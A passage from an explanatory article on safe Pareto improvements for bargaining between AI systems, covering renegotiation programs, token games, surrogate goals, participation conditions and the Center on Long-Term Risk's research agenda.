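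The language models that Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested could treat the two kinds of threat alike, but a threatener would still have to believe that they do.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Two AI systems could also limit the damage with renegotiation programs. A renegotiation program makes the same demands its owner would have made without it. If those demands lead to a conflict and the other side also has a renegotiation program, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both sides than the conflict. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome.

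In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor. A demands that its own values make up half of the successor's. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B sets off the device.

With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80 percent. When they fail to agree, both programs propose that each side try to take over without using a doomsday device. Because the proposals match, both sides follow them. A struggle for control could still be terrible, but both sides prefer it to the device.

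A has to choose its demand as if B would still set off the device. If A demanded more because it expected to be safe, B would lose leverage by taking part and might refuse.

Other fallbacks would prevent more of the damage. The two sides could simulate a war and accept its result, or they could hold a lottery. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests a lottery over a disputed territory, with each country's chance of winning it equal to its chance of winning a war. DiGiovanni cites single combat as a historical precedent for settling a war less destructively. None of these fallbacks requires the two sides to agree on what a fair settlement would have been.

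### When would each side take part?

An arrangement that benefits both sides only helps if neither is afraid to join it. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem with programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The morning slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the afternoon slot is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the evening slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither side gets anything.

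A submits a program that always chooses the morning, expecting B's assistant to give way to it. B reasons the same way and submits one that always chooses the afternoon. The assistants can read each other's code, but neither can adapt to what it reads, so the meeting never happens.

Suppose A adds this clause: "If we would otherwise choose different slots, and you have this clause too, meet in the evening." A gets 1 instead of 0 if B's program also has the clause, and nothing changes if it doesn't. So A can't lose by adding the clause, as long as B's program doesn't treat A more harshly because of it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this in general for parties that are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

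The clauses also have to match. A would rather fall back to the morning and B to the afternoon, so they could disagree about the fallback too. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the problem of selecting a safe Pareto improvement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by having each program list several acceptable fallbacks and then choose one that is on both lists. A can list its favourite outcome and any outcomes that give B no more than 1, which is the least B can get from an outcome that wastes nothing. Listing these gives B no reason to bargain harder, because B could get that much by giving in. A's list can depend on B's program, so A doesn't have to offer a poor fallback to a partner that would have accepted a better one.

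If B makes its list in the same way, both lists contain the evening slot. In general, this method guarantees each party at least as much as it would get from its worst efficient outcome. In the 60/40 game, that is 40, the amount a party gets by giving in. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as a guarantee that no player does worse than under its least preferred trade.

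The guarantee is valuable when a clash would be catastrophic, but the guaranteed minimum is low. If the other side demands nearly everything, giving in may leave a party with almost nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the parties won't always have a reason to go beyond this minimum.

The proof assumes both parties know the payoffs, choose their programs independently, and can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. It also assumes they don't expect anyone to punish them for adding these fallbacks to their lists. DiGiovanni has since identified some weaknesses. Agents might sort their rivals crudely into those that use safe Pareto improvements and those that don't, and then bargain harder with the first group. The published program also offers its fallback too freely, so a rival has little to lose by asking for more. DiGiovanni thinks a condition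 on the offer would fix this, but hasn't confirmed this formally. Unpublished work suggests the main argument may also hold when one party commits before the other.

### Promises that outsiders can check

People can't show each other their source code, and a government can't easily prove that its negotiators fear a pretend war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises an outsider can check by watching what the parties do. Courts could then enforce the promises, or the parties might keep them to protect their reputations.

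The simplest such promise is not to take certain actions. Suppose Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each can make a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is less useful to both of them. If Alice makes a believable promise not to use loopholes, Bob no longer needs that protection. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, every combination of demands is then worth 1 more to each of them. Clashing demands still clash, but each person ends up with 2 instead of 1.

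The parties can also replace their dispute with a "token game". Suppose melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Instead of acting at once, they promise to carry out a plan that depends on what they each write down. They then write their choices on paper and reveal them together.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the token game | Average payoffs with it |
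|---|---|---|
| Both choose an announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first chooses its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If only the first country writes "navy", they hold a lottery for the entire seaway, including the parts inside each country's established territory. The first country has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1, so the first country averages 5 and the second averages 2. If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide whether to share the disputed part peacefully or fight over it.

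The countries must actually fight half the time after a clash, because they make the choices themselves, with no commission to instruct, and would both write "navy" every time if a clash did them no harm. Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2, so the two games have the same structure and the countries can be expected to make the same choices in both.

Token games can't help in the 60/40 game. Each party's new payoffs have to follow a straight-line rule like the one above, or the game's structure would change. But when the parties divide the whole 100, whether 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, neither can gain unless the other loses. The rule therefore has to leave both outcomes unchanged, and a straight line that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, including the payoff from a fight. The seaway is different because awarding all of it to one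 country creates extra value that the countries can share by lottery. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no token game of this kind works for two players if the original game has two or more outcomes that they can't improve on.

They find a much more widely applicable method for parties that can prove what they would otherwise have done. Those parties can promise to replace any wasteful result with a better one, so a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever the original game could end wastefully. A party can prove this if, for example, everyone knows that it planned to follow the advice in a paper that has yet to appear. In most disputes, though, a party could just claim that it would have demanded more.

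### Would people demand more?

If conflict does less damage, parties have less reason to avoid it. In the 60/40 game with a loss of 50 from a fight, there is an equilibrium where both sides choose at random. Each demands 60 one time in ten and gets 49 on average. A fallback that gives each side 40 after a clash would raise that average to 49.9 if both sides kept demanding 60 equally often.

But a party that can count on the fallback has nothing to lose by demanding 60. It gets 60 if the other side demands 40, and if the other side demands 60, it gets 40, the same as if it had given in. If both sides reason this way, they clash every time and get 40 each. The fallback would never have hurt either side if both had kept their old demands, but because they raise them, it leaves them 9 points worse off.

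A party might therefore join only if it knows that joining won't provoke a higher demand. One version of this condition, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence, is that a party demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins the scheme, so joining doesn't worsen the other side's bargaining position.

Participation independence isn't enough to prevent the problem in the example. Both parties might decide to demand 60 because they expect to have the fallback, and then keep to that demand even if the other side declines to take part. Both would meet the condition, yet they would still clash every time. DiGiovanni also describes a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, which a party meets by making the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. In the example, such a party would demand 60 only one time in ten.

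DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the stricter condition is necessary. Participation independence may be enough for a party to join once the scheme exists, but the example suggests that both parties could still have been better off if nobody had invented it. When a clash would be catastrophic and the parties are likely to misjudge each other, the fallback may be worth having even if it leads them to demand more.

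It may help to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain. An agent that already cares about the surrogate goal has a reason not to provoke threats against it. If the agent's designers choose its bargaining policy first, knowing that later threats will be harmless, they risk little by making it more stubborn.

### An improvement on what?

Oesterheld has pointed out that it isn't enough to show that these proposals are better for both sides than the default, because the sides have other options. In the desert example, the default is to tell the commissions to do their best, and the agreement is better for both countries than that. But Aliceland could instead order its commission to demand the desert whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission learns of this and yields, Aliceland gets the desert every time, which is more than it could count on under the agreement.

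DiGiovanni and colleagues look for changes that improve on any strategy a party might choose, however aggressive. Even a country that has ordered its commission never to yield could add a renegotiation clause for cases where the other side doesn't yield either. Their result still depends on what the parties believe about each other.

Oesterheld has also suggested that a party first decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and only then consider what other commitments to make. The first decision then simply compares having the goal with not having it. This approach is convincing only if the party's other decisions don't change because it knows it will have the goal.

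### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements even if nobody pushes for them, but isn't confident enough to rely on that. An early commitment could rule them out by accident. For example, a system built never to accept less than 60 percent under any procedure couldn't agree to a fallback worth 40 percent, even to avoid a war. Or if a developer fixes a system's demands first and adds a surrogate goal later, rivals might refuse to cooperate because they suspect the designers inflated the demands.

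To reduce this risk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda proposes testing whether current models make rash commitments and drawing up a checklist of mistakes that could rule out safe Pareto improvements. The Center's researchers also plan to explain the issue to technical staff at AI companies and recommend precautions that take little effort, such as including good material on the subject in training data. They hope to have AI assistants do some of the remaining theoretical work, although they have found current models mostly poor at this kind of reasoning.

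Giving AI systems better ways to commit could make matters worse. If B can verify that A will honour a fallback, B can probably also verify that A will never accept less than 60. Macé and colleagues warn that such transparency may make aggressive commitments more believable and therefore more attractive. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, too, clashes become more common as imperfect attempts to commit become more reliable. DiGiovanni therefore wants the tools for cooperative commitments to develop faster than the tools for threats, which will be difficult where the same technology serves both purposes.
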